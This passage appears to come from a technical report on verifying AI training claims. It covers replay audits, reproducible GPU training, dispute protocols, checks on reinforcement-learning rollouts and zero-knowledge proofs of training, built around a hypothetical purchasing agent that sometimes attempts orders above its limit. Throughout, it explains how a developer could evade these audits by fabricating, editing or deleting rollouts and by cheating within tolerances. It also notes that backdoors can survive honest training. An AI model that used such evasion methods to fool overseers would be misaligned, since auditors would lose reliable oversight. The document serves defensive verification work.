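### Replaying suspicious updates first

An auditor might need fewer replays if they first check the updates they suspect. Xia and colleagues tested this with two numbers that training software already produces: how much the model's error changed from one update to the next, and how far the weights moved. Their system ranks all updates by how unusual these numbers are. It assigns 80% of the checks to the top 15% of updates and the rest to updates chosen at random from all those not yet selected.

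The first test of the whole procedure used a language model with 7 billion weights. The run had 100 updates, with a checkpoint every five, and contained three planted falsehoods: a false error report, a false report of how far the weights had moved, and a skipped update. The audit selected ten updates at random. The first seven passed. The eighth had a recorded weight change of zero, but the replay gave about 0.085, so the run failed and the audit stopped. Separate checks targeted at the other two falsehoods exposed them too, and an honest run passed.

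This audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Checking ten updates is not necessarily quick, because each check can require replaying several earlier updates. This audit had replayed 34 updates when it stopped.

The ranking worked well for only one of two kinds of cheating. Xia and colleagues tested each kind in three longer runs, falsifying five of the 200 updates in each run. When they quadrupled the learning rate, which controls the size of the weight changes, 9 of the 15 false updates ranked in the top 15%. When they skipped updates instead, only 1 of 15 did, while a random ranking would have put about two there. These are not detection rates, because the random part of the sample can still include updates outside the top group.

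They then measured the effect on audit time, using a smaller model and 100 updates. For each kind of cheating, they calculated how many checks would give at least a 90% chance of selecting a false update, and timed a complete audit with that many checks.

| Cheating | Checks, random | Checks, ranked | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 updates with four times the learning rate | 37 | 12 | -49% |
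| 10 updates with four times the learning rate | 20 | 6 | -67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | +38% |

Xia and colleagues chose these numbers using their knowledge of which updates were false. A real auditor wouldn't know this and so couldn't tell whether 12 checks were enough. The ranking also relies on numbers reported by the developer, who could invent smoother ones. A replay would expose an invented number only if the auditor selected that update.

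If the purchasing agent's auditor used the same split, 240 of the 300 checks would go to the suspicious group and 60 to the random draw. If all 20 false updates looked ordinary, the chance of catching at least one would fall from 96% to about 50%. An auditor who doesn't know how the developer might cheat should probably choose most of the checks at random.

### Why an honest replay can give a different result

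A mismatch does not prove that the record is false. Two honest runs of the same code often produce different weights, mainly because computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

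Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into thousands of parts, and different models of GPU combine the parts in different orders. The resulting differences are tiny at first but grow over many updates. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that training runs on three types of GPU diverged even with the same software version, the same random seed and the software's deterministic settings on.

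Donaghy and colleagues list further causes. Some processors compute $a \times b + c$ in one fused operation and round once, while others multiply, round, add and round again. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed produces different random numbers on different hardware. In a run that uses many GPUs, changing the number of GPUs can change the order of the data.

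Choi and colleagues handle this with a tolerance. A replay passes if its distance from the recorded weights is small compared with how far the weights moved in that block. But a developer can cheat within the tolerance. If the auditor accepts a deviation of 1% per update, a developer who always deviates in the same direction could shift the model by the equivalent of 20 full updates over 2,000 updates. Every replay starts from a recorded checkpoint that already contains the earlier deviations, so the auditor never sees them add up.

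The alternative is to make training bitwise reproducible and accept no difference between the replay and the record. Xia and colleagues do this by requiring the auditor to use the same type of GPU and the same software as the developer. Their replays matched the record exactly in all 2,100 updates they tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. However, the deterministic mode slowed training. The total slowdown for the 7-billion-weight model was 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the training texts, and computing and storing the digests accounted for less than one percentage point of it.

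Srivastava and colleagues found a way for the developer and the auditor to use different GPUs. Both compute with more digits than they need and round after each intermediate step, which usually removes the differences between the GPUs' results. Rounding fails when a value is so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU rounds up and the other down. The developer therefore records the direction of rounding in these cases, and the auditor copies it. With this method, three types of GPU produced identical training results, though only for models with 23 million and 117 million weights.

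### A run that anyone can replay

The most complete attempt so far is Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-weight language model from the company Gensyn. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 48 GPUs so that anyone could replay any update on a single device, such as an ordinary NVIDIA graphics card or an Apple computer, and get exactly the same bits.

Everything that affects rounding had to happen in a fixed order. On all supported hardware, Gensyn's software library RepOps adds numbers in the same order, never uses the fused operation, and sets extremely small numbers to zero. It computes each random number directly from the seed and a position, so the result doesn't depend on how the hardware divides the work. The training texts stay in the same order however many GPUs take part. During a replay, the single device does the work of the 48 GPUs one GPU at a time and combines their results in the original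 order.

Donaghy and colleagues published the data, the training code, a digest for each of the 80,957 updates and a checkpoint after every 100. To check an update between two checkpoints, an auditor may first have to replay the updates since the earlier checkpoint, but can compare digests after each one.

A well-optimised PyTorch version of the same model processed 5.2 times as much text per second on the six machines used for the run, not counting the time spent on digests. Computing the digests took about six more seconds per update, which widens the gap to about 6.7 times. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of that time by computing the digests on the GPUs. Arun and colleagues had earlier measured an overhead of only about 60% with RepOps, for a Llama model of similar size on one GPU. The difference may be largely due to the baseline, since Donaghy and colleagues compared their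 run with a version of PyTorch tuned for speed.

Donaghy and colleagues kept the slowdown to fivefold only by training with 8-bit numbers. The reproducible 16-bit version was slower, at about a twelfth of PyTorch's speed on one machine. The 8-bit model had a higher error than a 16-bit version trained in the usual way. The slow training also limited them to a tenth of the text that a comparable open model was trained on, and Open-1B does worse on standard tests.

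No single auditor is likely to check the whole run. A single data-centre GPU would need about 15 minutes per update and more than two years for all of them, at the speed measured on one machine by Donaghy and colleagues. They want many volunteers to check individual updates until all of them are covered. The volunteers would need some coordination, because if they picked updates at random, about 37% would still be unchecked after 80,957 replays, the number of updates in the run.

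The single digest at the end of the run only fixes what Gensyn claims, and the proof comes from the replays. Donaghy and colleagues therefore overstate its role when they write that the digest proves that the model was trained exactly as declared. Gensyn also has a commercial interest in verified training. RepOps is proprietary, and Srivastava and colleagues list Gensyn among services that train models for clients. An auditor who replays an update with Gensyn's library would reproduce any fault in that library, so a second implementation written by someone else would be a better check.

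### Replays on the developer's own machine

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the developer's machine replay updates during training. After each update, their software records digests of the data and of the training state before and after. A random number derived from these digests determines whether the machine must repeat the update immediately. The auditor later checks a signed certificate and does no training.

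Much of the saving comes from how the software records the weights. After every update, it multiplies them by a fixed set of vectors and hashes the much smaller result, rather than hashing all the weights. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to the weights can leave this result the same only if it involves many weights, so it is easier to notice in a replay.

With 1% of updates replayed, training a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This overhead is much lower than Open-1B's, but the auditor has to trust more. The program that chooses the updates and signs the certificate runs on a computer that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma obfuscate this program, scrambling its code to make it hard to understand or change. They assume that the developer can't imitate it, extract its code or alter it without invalidating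 the certificate. They call this an engineering assumption. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace it, but would take more computation. The assumption may be good enough for the public ranking of research models that they built, but it is much weaker against a company with skilled engineers and a lot to hide.

A replay rate of 1% is also low for a short run. If each update independently has a 1% chance of being replayed, an auditor has only an 18% chance of catching at least one of 20 false updates. There would have to be about 300 false updates for that chance to reach 95%. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any amount of poisoned data large enough to matter, but they spread the poisoned data evenly through training. A developer who put it all into a few updates would probably escape detection.

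The developer must also be unable to restart after an unlucky draw. Liu and Sharma therefore register each attempt in advance and count an abandoned run as a failure.

### Settling a dispute between two runs

When a replay fails, the developer can claim that the auditor made a mistake or fabricated the failure. Srivastava and colleagues designed their system so that an auditor has to show a third party exactly where the two computations diverge. Verde does the same but locates the divergence more precisely. It is meant for a client who pays two or more companies to do the same training run, but an auditor could use it by commissioning a second run of the developer's training.

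If both runs end with the same digest, there is no dispute. Otherwise, there must be a first update at which both sides started from the same state and arrived at different ones, so at least one of them computed that update incorrectly. A referee finds this update step by step.

Suppose both sides saved a checkpoint after every 100 of the purchasing agent's 2,000 updates. The checkpoint digests agree at update 1,300 and differ at 1,400. Both sides rerun these 100 updates, reporting a digest after every fifth, then rerun the five updates in which the digests first differ. The search takes each side 105 extra updates, or about 5% of the run.

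The referee then examines the disputed update, which is a long list of operations such as matrix multiplications. Each side reports digests of every operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee looks for the first operation where the two sides agree on the inputs but not the outputs. Each side's digests must combine into the one it reported for the whole update, so neither side can change its account halfway through. The referee has to recompute only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

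If at least one side is honest, Verde guarantees that the referee accepts the correct result. Unlike sampling, it is certain to catch even a single false update. But it requires a complete second run, and both sides must use RepOps, which slows training, so that honest results match. If all sides cheat in the same way, their digests match and nobody notices.

### When the record is true but the training was unsafe

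A perfect replay shows only that the recorded code and data produced the recorded weights. If the purchasing agent's reward code adds the speed bonus after the cap, the replay will reproduce the rewards of 1.2, and the record will pass. An auditor has to read the reward code or the recorded rewards to notice that the developer's claim is wrong.

A true training record can still describe bad data. Berghoff stresses that the procedure shows which data the developer used, but not whether anyone had manipulated them. In 2020, Berghoff considered the available methods for detecting poisoned data unreliable. Xia and colleagues say their audit can't catch harmful data that the developer openly committed to. Donaghy and colleagues write that a true record doesn't remove bias but helps auditors see where to look for it.

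The purchasing agent's developer probably began with another company's language model. The commitment to the starting weights shows which model it was, but not how that company trained it. If the model already had a backdoor, the backdoor could survive 2,000 updates made exactly as recorded, and every replay would still match the record.

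## Why are reinforcement learning records harder to check?

A developer who trains a model on a fixed collection of texts can publish a digest of every text before training starts. The purchasing agent's developer can't do this, because most of the training data doesn't exist until training is under way. Each version of the policy generates the rollouts used to train the next version.

An auditor who replays only the weight updates takes the rollouts as given and leaves most of the computation unchecked. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, used reinforcement learning to train a model with 32 billion weights, and generating the rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computation as the updates. Shavit lists the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning among the properties an inspector could check. A larger share means that more of the training data must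 be checked separately.

### What the developer can fix in advance

The developer can still commit to everything that produces the rollouts: the environment code, the task list, the reward code and the rule for choosing random seeds. The policies and rollouts get their digests as they come into existence. One round of training could go like this:

1. The developer publishes a digest of the current policy.
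2. A public random number, drawn afterwards, determines the tasks and the seeds for the agent's random choices.
3. The agent produces its rollouts, and the developer publishes a digest that covers all of them.
4. The training software computes the update from these rollouts, which gives the next policy.

The order of the steps matters. A developer who could choose the seeds in step 2 might try many and keep one where the agent happens to behave well. If step 3 came after step 4, the developer could rewrite the rollouts to suit the record.

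INTELLECT-2 used a simple version of the seed rule. Volunteers' computers generated the rollouts, and Jaghouar and colleagues wanted to stop them from picking easy tasks. Each computer therefore drew its tasks with the seed

$$\text{seed} = \text{address} \times \text{step} + \text{number of submissions for this step},$$

and the validators, the computers that checked the submissions, repeated the draw. This seed fixes the tasks but not the agent's random choices while it works on them.

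The digest in step 3 also has to cover rollouts that training doesn't use. INTELLECT-2 dropped every group of attempts with equal rewards, because the model can't learn from such a group, and kept generating until it had a full batch. If all of the purchasing agent's attempts at a task included an order above 500 euros and earned 0, this filter would drop the whole group, and the training data would contain no record of those attempts. Checking a claim that the agent never tried such an order therefore requires everything it generated.

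The task list could also be incomplete. For ordinary training texts, Choi and colleagues' memorisation test can check whether the model learned a declared text at the recorded point in training. Reinforcement learning has no fixed text to memorise. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much the model's success rate and behaviour on a suspected task changed between the start and end of reinforcement learning. In the main tests, on mathematics problems, the resulting score was higher for a task from the training set than for one outside it about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For tasks that involve tools, the figure was about 70%. The method works poorly on tasks the model could already solve, and the auditor has to suspect a particular task before testing it. It could support an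 accusation that the developer trained on a known set of tasks, but it can't show that a list is complete.

### What a rollout record must hold

Each field in the record makes a different check possible:

| Field | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Digest of the policy version | Whether this policy existed at that point in the run, and whether it could have written the text |
| Task and seed | Whether the agent got the task that the draw required |
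| Observations, including the system prompt and tool descriptions | Whether a rerun starts from the same input |
| Actions, as exact tokens, with their probabilities | Whether each action was in the allowed set, and whether the policy assigns similar probabilities |
| Tool calls and tool responses | Whether the harness carried out or refused each call, and what the agent saw next |
| Everything the reward code received, and the reward | Whether the reward code gives the same result, and whether the grader received anything it shouldn't |
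| Advantage, and the update that used the rollout | Whether the rollout affected training as the settings require |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The record must include the exact tokens because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and each split is a different input to the model. For the last row, the auditor also needs the rewards of the other attempts in the group.

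Many training algorithms use the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under an earlier one. If a token's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.24, the ratio is 1.2. A false record of the earlier probability would change the update even if the text and the reward were both correct. Jaghouar and colleagues found that the probabilities from their text-generation software weren't numerically stable, so they recomputed them on the training cluster, using the policy from the start of each training step instead of the older policy that generated the rollout. The record should name the policy and software used to compute each probability, because a checker who uses different ones could mistake an accurately recorded value for a false one.

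With such a record, a program can test every logged action against the allowed set and recompute every reward that depends only on code. In INTELLECT-2, an answer earned 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't, minus 0.0003 for each token by which it missed the length requested in the task. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens to a task that asked for 4,000 therefore earned

$$1 - 0.0003 \times |4000 - 3000| = 0.7.$$

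A wrong answer of the same length earned -0.3. The only check listed for validators on reported rewards was that they fell within set bounds, so a false report of 0.7 would pass. Recomputing the reward from the answer would expose the false report.

A fabricated rollout can pass both tests. Suppose the purchasing agent often tries to place large orders. Its developer could write a rollout in which the agent asks a human instead, run the reward code on it and log the result. The rollout would pass because every action in it is allowed and the logged reward matches the code's output. If the developer also trains on this rollout, a replay of the update will match too. The record would then describe the update accurately, even though the agent never took the actions in the rollout.

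### Did the policy write this rollout?

To check where a rollout came from, the auditor can run the claimed policy on the logged text and compare the results with values saved when the text was generated. This is much faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the logged tokens at once instead of producing them one by one.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a practical check. A language model computes the probabilities of the next token from a list of internal values called the hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. TOPLOC saves the 128 largest entries once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding differences between computers mostly affect small values. It stores the entries and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. A rollout of 3,200 tokens needs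 about 26 kilobytes, and a million such rollouts need about 26 gigabytes.

The checker recomputes the hidden states from the logged text and compares the same 128 entries. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. TOPLOC rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits of the remaining entries differ too much on average.

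Ong and colleagues tested honest runs on two types of GPU and with three versions of the software for one part of the model, and at most 28 exponents differed. When they used a different model, at least 125 did. Adding a hidden instruction, even a short one to always praise tacos, changed at least 67. The method made no errors in any of these tests.

That result is slightly weaker than it sounds, because Ong and colleagues set the thresholds after looking at the errors in some of the same tests. They tested each pair of GPU set-ups on 1,200 responses, from 400 prompts on each of three models. Seeing no false alarms in that many responses is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.25%, or 2,500 false alarms in a million rollouts. The true rate is probably lower, since honest runs stayed well below the thresholds.

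In INTELLECT-2, computing these values slowed text generation by only about 1%. Jaghouar and colleagues report that checking was up to 100 times as fast as generation. The validators checked a random sample of the submissions, typically within a minute, and the system expelled any computer that submitted a file they rejected. However, these checks protected a developer from its volunteers. An outsider checking the developer has to run the validator and needs access to the weights of every policy version it tests.

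### Text that another writer supplied

TOPLOC can miss fabricated rollouts because the hidden states it checks depend on the policy and the text, but not on who wrote the text. The purchasing agent's developer could write the rollout in which the agent asks a human, feed it to the real policy, and save the resulting values, which would match perfectly. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for the case where one model writes the text and a model that needs more compute only processes it.

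INTELLECT-2 therefore also examined the probabilities of the chosen tokens. A model gives most tokens in its own text a probability near 1. If a smaller model wrote the text, the larger model also gives many tokens a probability near 0, and the validators looked for this second peak. They also required each answer to end either at the maximum length or with an end marker that the model gave a probability above 0.1, because a volunteer could otherwise save work by cutting answers short. INTELLECT-2 reports no error rates for these checks.

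Checks on the policy's probabilities would probably miss a small edit. Suppose the agent wrote an order for 5,000 euros, and the developer changed the amount to 500 in the record and removed the refusal that followed. If the policy had also assigned a fairly high probability to 500, the probabilities would look normal.

The developer might not need to edit any rollouts. If the agent attempts a large order in 10% of its rollouts, the developer can delete those and generate replacements until no rollout in the record contains one. The policy produced every rollout that remains, so checking them individually will not reveal that others were deleted.

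Fixed seeds for the agent's random choices would prevent both tricks. Take the agent that orders from its regular supplier with a probability of 67%, asks a human with 24%, and places a large order with 9%. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. The agent orders from the supplier if the number is below 0.67, asks a human if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and places the large order if it is above 0.91. If the seed gives 0.95, the record must show the large order. An entry of "ask a human" would contradict the seed, and deleting the rollout would leave a gap where the seed should be.

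This also works if the auditor's computer gives slightly different probabilities. If it computes 67.1% instead of 67%, the two computers disagree only when the random number falls between 0.670 and 0.671, about once in 1,000 draws. The auditor can tolerate mismatches that close to a boundary and treat the others as evidence of a false record. The auditor should test each token against the logged text before it, rather than have the model regenerate the whole rollout. Otherwise a single legitimate mismatch could lead the agent to choose another supplier, and nothing after that point would match.

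### Rollouts from older policies

Many developers generate rollouts and update the weights at the same time for efficiency. In INTELLECT-2, sending the 62 gigabytes of new weights to the volunteers took 14 minutes on average. By the time their rollouts came back, the policy that generated them was at least two steps old. This delay is not a sign of cheating. In a test with a smaller model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that training with a delay of up to four steps worked as well as training without one.

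An auditor can't infer which policy version generated a rollout from the rollout's place in the run. The purchasing agent's update 1,300 might use rollouts from versions 1,296 and 1,297, so the record has to give the version for each rollout. If the software loads new weights while a rollout is in progress, the record must give the version for each token.

The auditor also needs the old weights. INTELLECT-2's distribution servers kept only the last five versions. If the purchasing agent's model has 8 billion weights, one version takes 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and all 2,000 versions would take 32 terabytes. The developer could save only some versions and recreate the others by replaying updates from the nearest saved one, but this adds work to every check.

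Even with the right weights, the auditor may be unable to tell two neighbouring versions apart. Ong and colleagues note that small weight changes from further training are much harder to detect than a different model. INTELLECT-2 used a learning rate of 0.0000003 and made eight updates with each batch of rollouts, so with a typical optimiser a weight would move by at most about 0.0000024 over those eight updates. The volunteers' software used a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, which is fifty times that movement. Most weights of that size would therefore round to the same value in both versions.

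A mix-up between neighbouring versions of the policy hardly matters for establishing what the agent did in training, because the two behave almost identically. The weakness is more serious if the developer generated the rollouts with a secretly altered copy of the policy, since a small alteration might pass the same check.

### What an auditor can't run again

The rest of the rollout comes from outside the model. If the purchasing agent searched a supplier's website in March, the prices may have changed by June. Some actions are also unsafe to repeat, because rerunning `submit_order` on the live system would buy the paper a second time.

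An auditor can check what the agent did after receiving a logged web page, but not whether the website ever served that page. A developer can avoid the problem by training on saved copies of websites and committing to them in advance, but this makes the environment less realistic. Otherwise, someone other than the developer has to vouch for the website's responses. The website could sign them cryptographically, or the auditor could route the agent's traffic through its own server and record a digest of each response.

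Tests that run on the developer's own machines are easier to repeat. INTELLECT-2 checked mathematical answers against known solutions and ran the model's programs through automatic tests. Even so, a program that barely meets a time limit on one computer may exceed it on another, so the record should include running times.

When another language model supplies the reward, the auditor can run it again on the logged input if the same version still exists. Suppose repeated scores for the same rollout typically vary by 0.05. A recorded reward 0.03 above the auditor's could then be due to chance. Across 3,000 rollouts, though, these random differences almost cancel out, and the two averages should agree to within about 0.003. If the recorded rewards are 0.01 higher on average, the developer probably used a different model, gave it different instructions or changed its scores.

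### Exact replay of the whole loop

None of these tolerances would be needed if the whole loop were deterministic, with the same code and seeds always producing the same rollouts and weights. The exact replays by Xia and colleagues and by Donaghy and colleagues covered updates on existing texts. Reinforcement learning also generates text, usually with software that handles many requests at once. The number of requests can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which changes the last digits of the probabilities. The same prompt and seed may then give a different token on a busy machine than on an idle one.

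To prevent this, the generation software has to add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it is handling. The training software should also compute exactly the same probabilities as the generation software, which it didn't in INTELLECT-2. Finally, the record must contain everything that depended on timing. Volunteers with faster computers delivered their rollouts earlier, which affected which rollouts ended up in each batch. An auditor can't reproduce that timing, but doesn't need to if the record lists which rollouts went into each update.

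The record must also include software settings that seem to have nothing to do with learning. Jaghouar and colleagues tried a standard option that makes training code run faster, and the model's performance collapsed late in training. They suspect a fault in one piece of generated code, and they switched the option off for the whole run. Even if the record is honest, an auditor who replays the run with a different setting could get a very different model.

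*FSPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent example of a replay checklist for reinforcement learning. Its controller adjusts training settings during the run, such as how many attempts the model makes at each task and how much randomness it uses. This makes auditing harder, because the settings file no longer determines which settings are used. For each decision, the software first logs a digest of the information available to the controller, then the choice and its probability, and then the cost and the result. It fixes the log with a digest before adding any scores that the controller must not see. A replay recomputes each step and reports the first entry that differs.

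The checklist has ten items, including the code version, the settings, the available choices and the replay of each step. Hu and colleagues verified seven of them, but only in a small simulation where fixed formulas determine every result. For the real training runs, which used a language model with 3 billion weights, their table marks all ten items as "recorded". The public release leaves out the weights and checkpoints, so an outsider couldn't use it to repeat the training.

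The most useful idea for auditors is probably to log both the value the controller requested for each setting and the value the training software applied. The paper shows why both are necessary. According to one passage, the software can change only the learning rate and the number of small training steps, but according to another, it also applied every requested change in randomness and in the number of attempts.

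### How many rollouts to check

Suppose the purchasing agent's training produced a million rollouts. The auditor picks 3,000 at random after the developer has committed to all of them, examines them and finds no violation. If a share $p$ of all rollouts contained a violation, the chance of this result would be about

$$(1-p)^{3000}.$$

For $p = 0.1\%$ this is 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.1%, but 0.1% of a million is still 1,000 rollouts. Larger samples give tighter limits:

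| Rollouts checked, all clean | Violations that remain plausible |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | up to about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | up to about 100 |
| 260,000 | up to about 10 |

As with false updates, only a nearly complete check is likely to catch a single violation. The limits in the table also assume that the check detects every violation in the sample. If it misses one in ten, the limit for a clean sample of 3,000 is about 1,100 violations.

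Whether sampling is necessary depends on the check. A program can compare every action in a million rollouts with the allowed set, so there is no reason to test only 3,000. Rerunning the policy on all of them would take at least 1% of the generation time, judging by INTELLECT-2's best case. If generation took 1,000 GPU-days, that is ten GPU-days or more, which may be acceptable for an important audit. People are much slower and would need 250 hours to read 3,000 rollouts at five minutes each.

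Suppose a program tests all one million rollouts and finds no order above 500 euros, while the auditor checks the origin of only 3,000 and finds them genuine. Up to about 1,000 of the other rollouts could still be fabricated, and each could have replaced a real rollout in which the agent tried to place a large order.

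## Can compliance be proved without disclosing code, data or weights?

Most of the checks so far require the developer to hand over files, and the purchasing agent's developer has good reasons to refuse. Anyone who gets the weights can copy the product. The rollouts contain supplier prices and customers' messages, and the reward code would help competitors train a similar agent. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that trained models can also memorise and leak sensitive examples, so an institution may withhold weights to protect other people's data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes the resulting conflict between laws that call for audits, such as the EU's AI Act, and developers who want to keep their models and data private.

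There are three ways to prove compliance without disclosing code, data or weights. The developer can publish a cryptographic proof that it followed the rule. It can run the auditor's checks in protected hardware, which outputs the result without releasing the files. Or the developer and the auditor can put their files on a computer that neither of them controls alone.

### How a proof of training works

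A zero-knowledge proof convinces an auditor that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. An honest developer can always produce one for a true statement. A dishonest developer can't produce one for a false statement, except with a negligible probability and assuming that it can't break the underlying cryptography. For one training update, the procedure has four steps:

1. The developer publishes commitments to the old weights, the data and the new weights.
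2. The two sides write the update as a list of equations, called arithmetic constraints.
3. The developer computes a proof that the committed numbers satisfy all the equations.
4. The auditor checks the proof, which takes far less work than the update.

The equations in step 2 may use only additions and multiplications of whole numbers, and all results are remainders after division by a huge prime $p$. Decimals therefore need a scale. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.5 becomes 500 and a gradient of 0.2 becomes 200. If the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight $w'$ has to satisfy

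$$100\,w' = 100\,w - g,$$

and 498 does, because 49,800 = 50,000 - 200. When the division leaves a remainder, the equation gets an extra term for it, and another constraint keeps that term small.

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, which fits this format, but the units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through do not. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) solves this by having the developer supply two extra secret numbers for each input $z$: its absolute value $u$, and a bit $s$ that is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. The constraints are then $z = u(2s-1)$ for the input and $a = us$ for the output. For $z = -3$, the developer supplies $u = 3$ and $s = 0$, which gives $-3 = 3 \times (-1)$ and an output of 0.

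Most of these systems use the sumcheck protocol for step 3, which lets an auditor check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the developer claims that the four values of $g(x,y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy$, with $x$ and $y$ each 0 or 1, add up to 11.

1. The developer adds up the values over $y$ only and sends the result, $2 + 7x$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 9, and the auditor checks that they add up to 11.
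2. The auditor picks a random $x$, say 5, where the developer's formula gives 37. The developer now has to show that $g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 37$.
3. The developer sends $g(5,y) = 11 + 15y$. Its values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 26, which add up to 37.
4. The auditor picks a random $y$, say 3, where this formula gives 56. A single evaluation confirms that $g(5,3) = 56$.

A developer who falsely claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula agrees with the true one at a random $x$ with probability at most $1/p$, where $p$ has about 77 digits. The auditor's work grows with the number of variables, so a sum of about a million terms over 20 variables takes only 20 rounds.

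In a real proof, the auditor doesn't know $g$, because it contains the secret weights. The developer uses the commitment to prove the one value the auditor needs at the end, and random masks keep the messages from leaking anything else. The two sides don't have to be online at the same time, because the developer can replace the auditor's random choices with hashes of everything it has sent so far.

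### How a rule becomes a constraint

Number the purchasing agent's four tools from 1 to 4. An action $a$ is in the allowed set exactly when

$$(a-1)(a-2)(a-3)(a-4) = 0.$$

For a forbidden action with the number 7, the product is 360, so no valid proof exists.

This gets unwieldy with thousands of allowed actions and millions of log entries. A lookup argument checks them all at once. The developer counts how often each allowed action $t_j$ appears in the secret log $s_1, s_2, \dots$, commits to the counts $m_j$, and proves for a random $\beta$ that

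$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\beta + s_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\beta + t_j}.$$

If the log contains two searches (coded 1) and one question to a human (coded 4), both sides equal $2/(\beta+1) + 1/(\beta+4)$. A forbidden action (coded 7) would add $1/(\beta+7)$ to the left side, and no counts on the right could make the two sides equal except at a few values of $\beta$.

Remainders have no natural order, so the proof can't directly check that the reward is at most 1. Instead, the developer multiplies the reward by 1,000 to get $r$ and proves that $1000 - r$ appears in a table of the numbers from 0 to 2,000, which is true exactly when the reward is between -1 and 1. For example, a reward of 0.7 gives 300, which is in the table. A reward of 1.2 gives -200, which becomes the remainder $p - 200$ and is far too large to be in the table.

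Both constraints apply to numbers in a log, so a complete proof must also cover how the harness turns the model's text into tool calls. Otherwise the developer could log the text of a large order as a search.

### What the existing systems prove

Sun and colleagues' system zkDL proves a complete update of a small network. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also known as VeriLoRA, does this for language models, but trains only a LoRA adapter, the small set of added weights. Its proof covers the model's output, the gradients and the change to the adapter.

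*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also proves adapter training, and adds a policy on the training data. The developer commits to a manifest of its data sources and licences, and the proof includes counters that enforce a quota for each source. A rule that at most 5% of the examples come from customer emails would become a limit on a sum, like the purchasing agent's daily budget. The proofs of single updates combine into one proof for the whole run, which shows that the released model came from a public starting model and the committed data.

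zkLLMPoT leaves out the training path altogether and proves how a finished model scores on texts that the auditor chooses. The auditor first fixes the scoring formula and the range of acceptable scores. The developer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor reveal the texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves the committed model's score.

| System | What the proof covers | Tested on | Reported time to produce |
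|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One full update | 10 million weights, 64 images | Under 1 second |
| zkLoRA | One adapter update | 3 to 13 billion weights, one text | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 for commitments |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Adapter training on committed data, with quotas | LoRA adapters, texts of 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds per update |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on chosen texts | 0.125 to 13 billion weights, 512 tokens | 16 to 131 seconds, plus just over 2 minutes per billion weights for commitments |

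Verification takes under 4 seconds for zkLoRA, and under half a second for zkLLMPoT and for the final proof in Verifiable Fine-Tuning. The times to produce a proof need a closer look.

zkLoRA reportedly scales to models with 13 billion weights. For the slower of the two models of that size, an update on a single text took about 13 minutes, including the commitments. The purchasing agent's training uses a million rollouts, or 500 per update. If the time grew in proportion to the number of texts, a million rollouts would take almost nine years on one GPU, even for the smallest model tested, which has 3 billion weights. The actual time might be shorter, because some of the work doesn't depend on the number of texts.

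If the times Akgül and colleagues claim are right, proving a run of 2,000 updates would take 9 to 17 hours. It is hard to judge how well this would carry over to the purchasing agent, because proving time depends heavily on the size of the underlying model, and their headline figures don't include that size.

The zkLLMPoT figures are estimates, not timings of a complete proof. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on made-up inputs, multiplied each time by how often the model uses the operation, and added up the results. They interpolated some of the costs from measurements at other sizes. They say the totals are for the "covered operators", but a reader who sees only "131 seconds at 13B" could easily take it for the time of a full proof.

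The zkLLMPoT paper also compares its system with Kaizen, an earlier one that takes 882 seconds to prove one update of a network with 10 million weights. But Kaizen proves a training step, while zkLLMPoT proves only that a model produced a certain score. That is a much smaller computation, and its size doesn't depend on the length of the training run.

Which system is useful depends on the developer's claim. zkLLMPoT could support a claim about learned behaviour. The auditor could write situations in which a large order is tempting and ask for a proof of the probability the model assigns to that order. zkLLMPoT couldn't support the claim about the reward cap, because a model trained on rewards of 1.2 might get the same score. The proof also uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so the auditor needs evidence that this copy behaves like the model on sale.

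### Proving where a score came from

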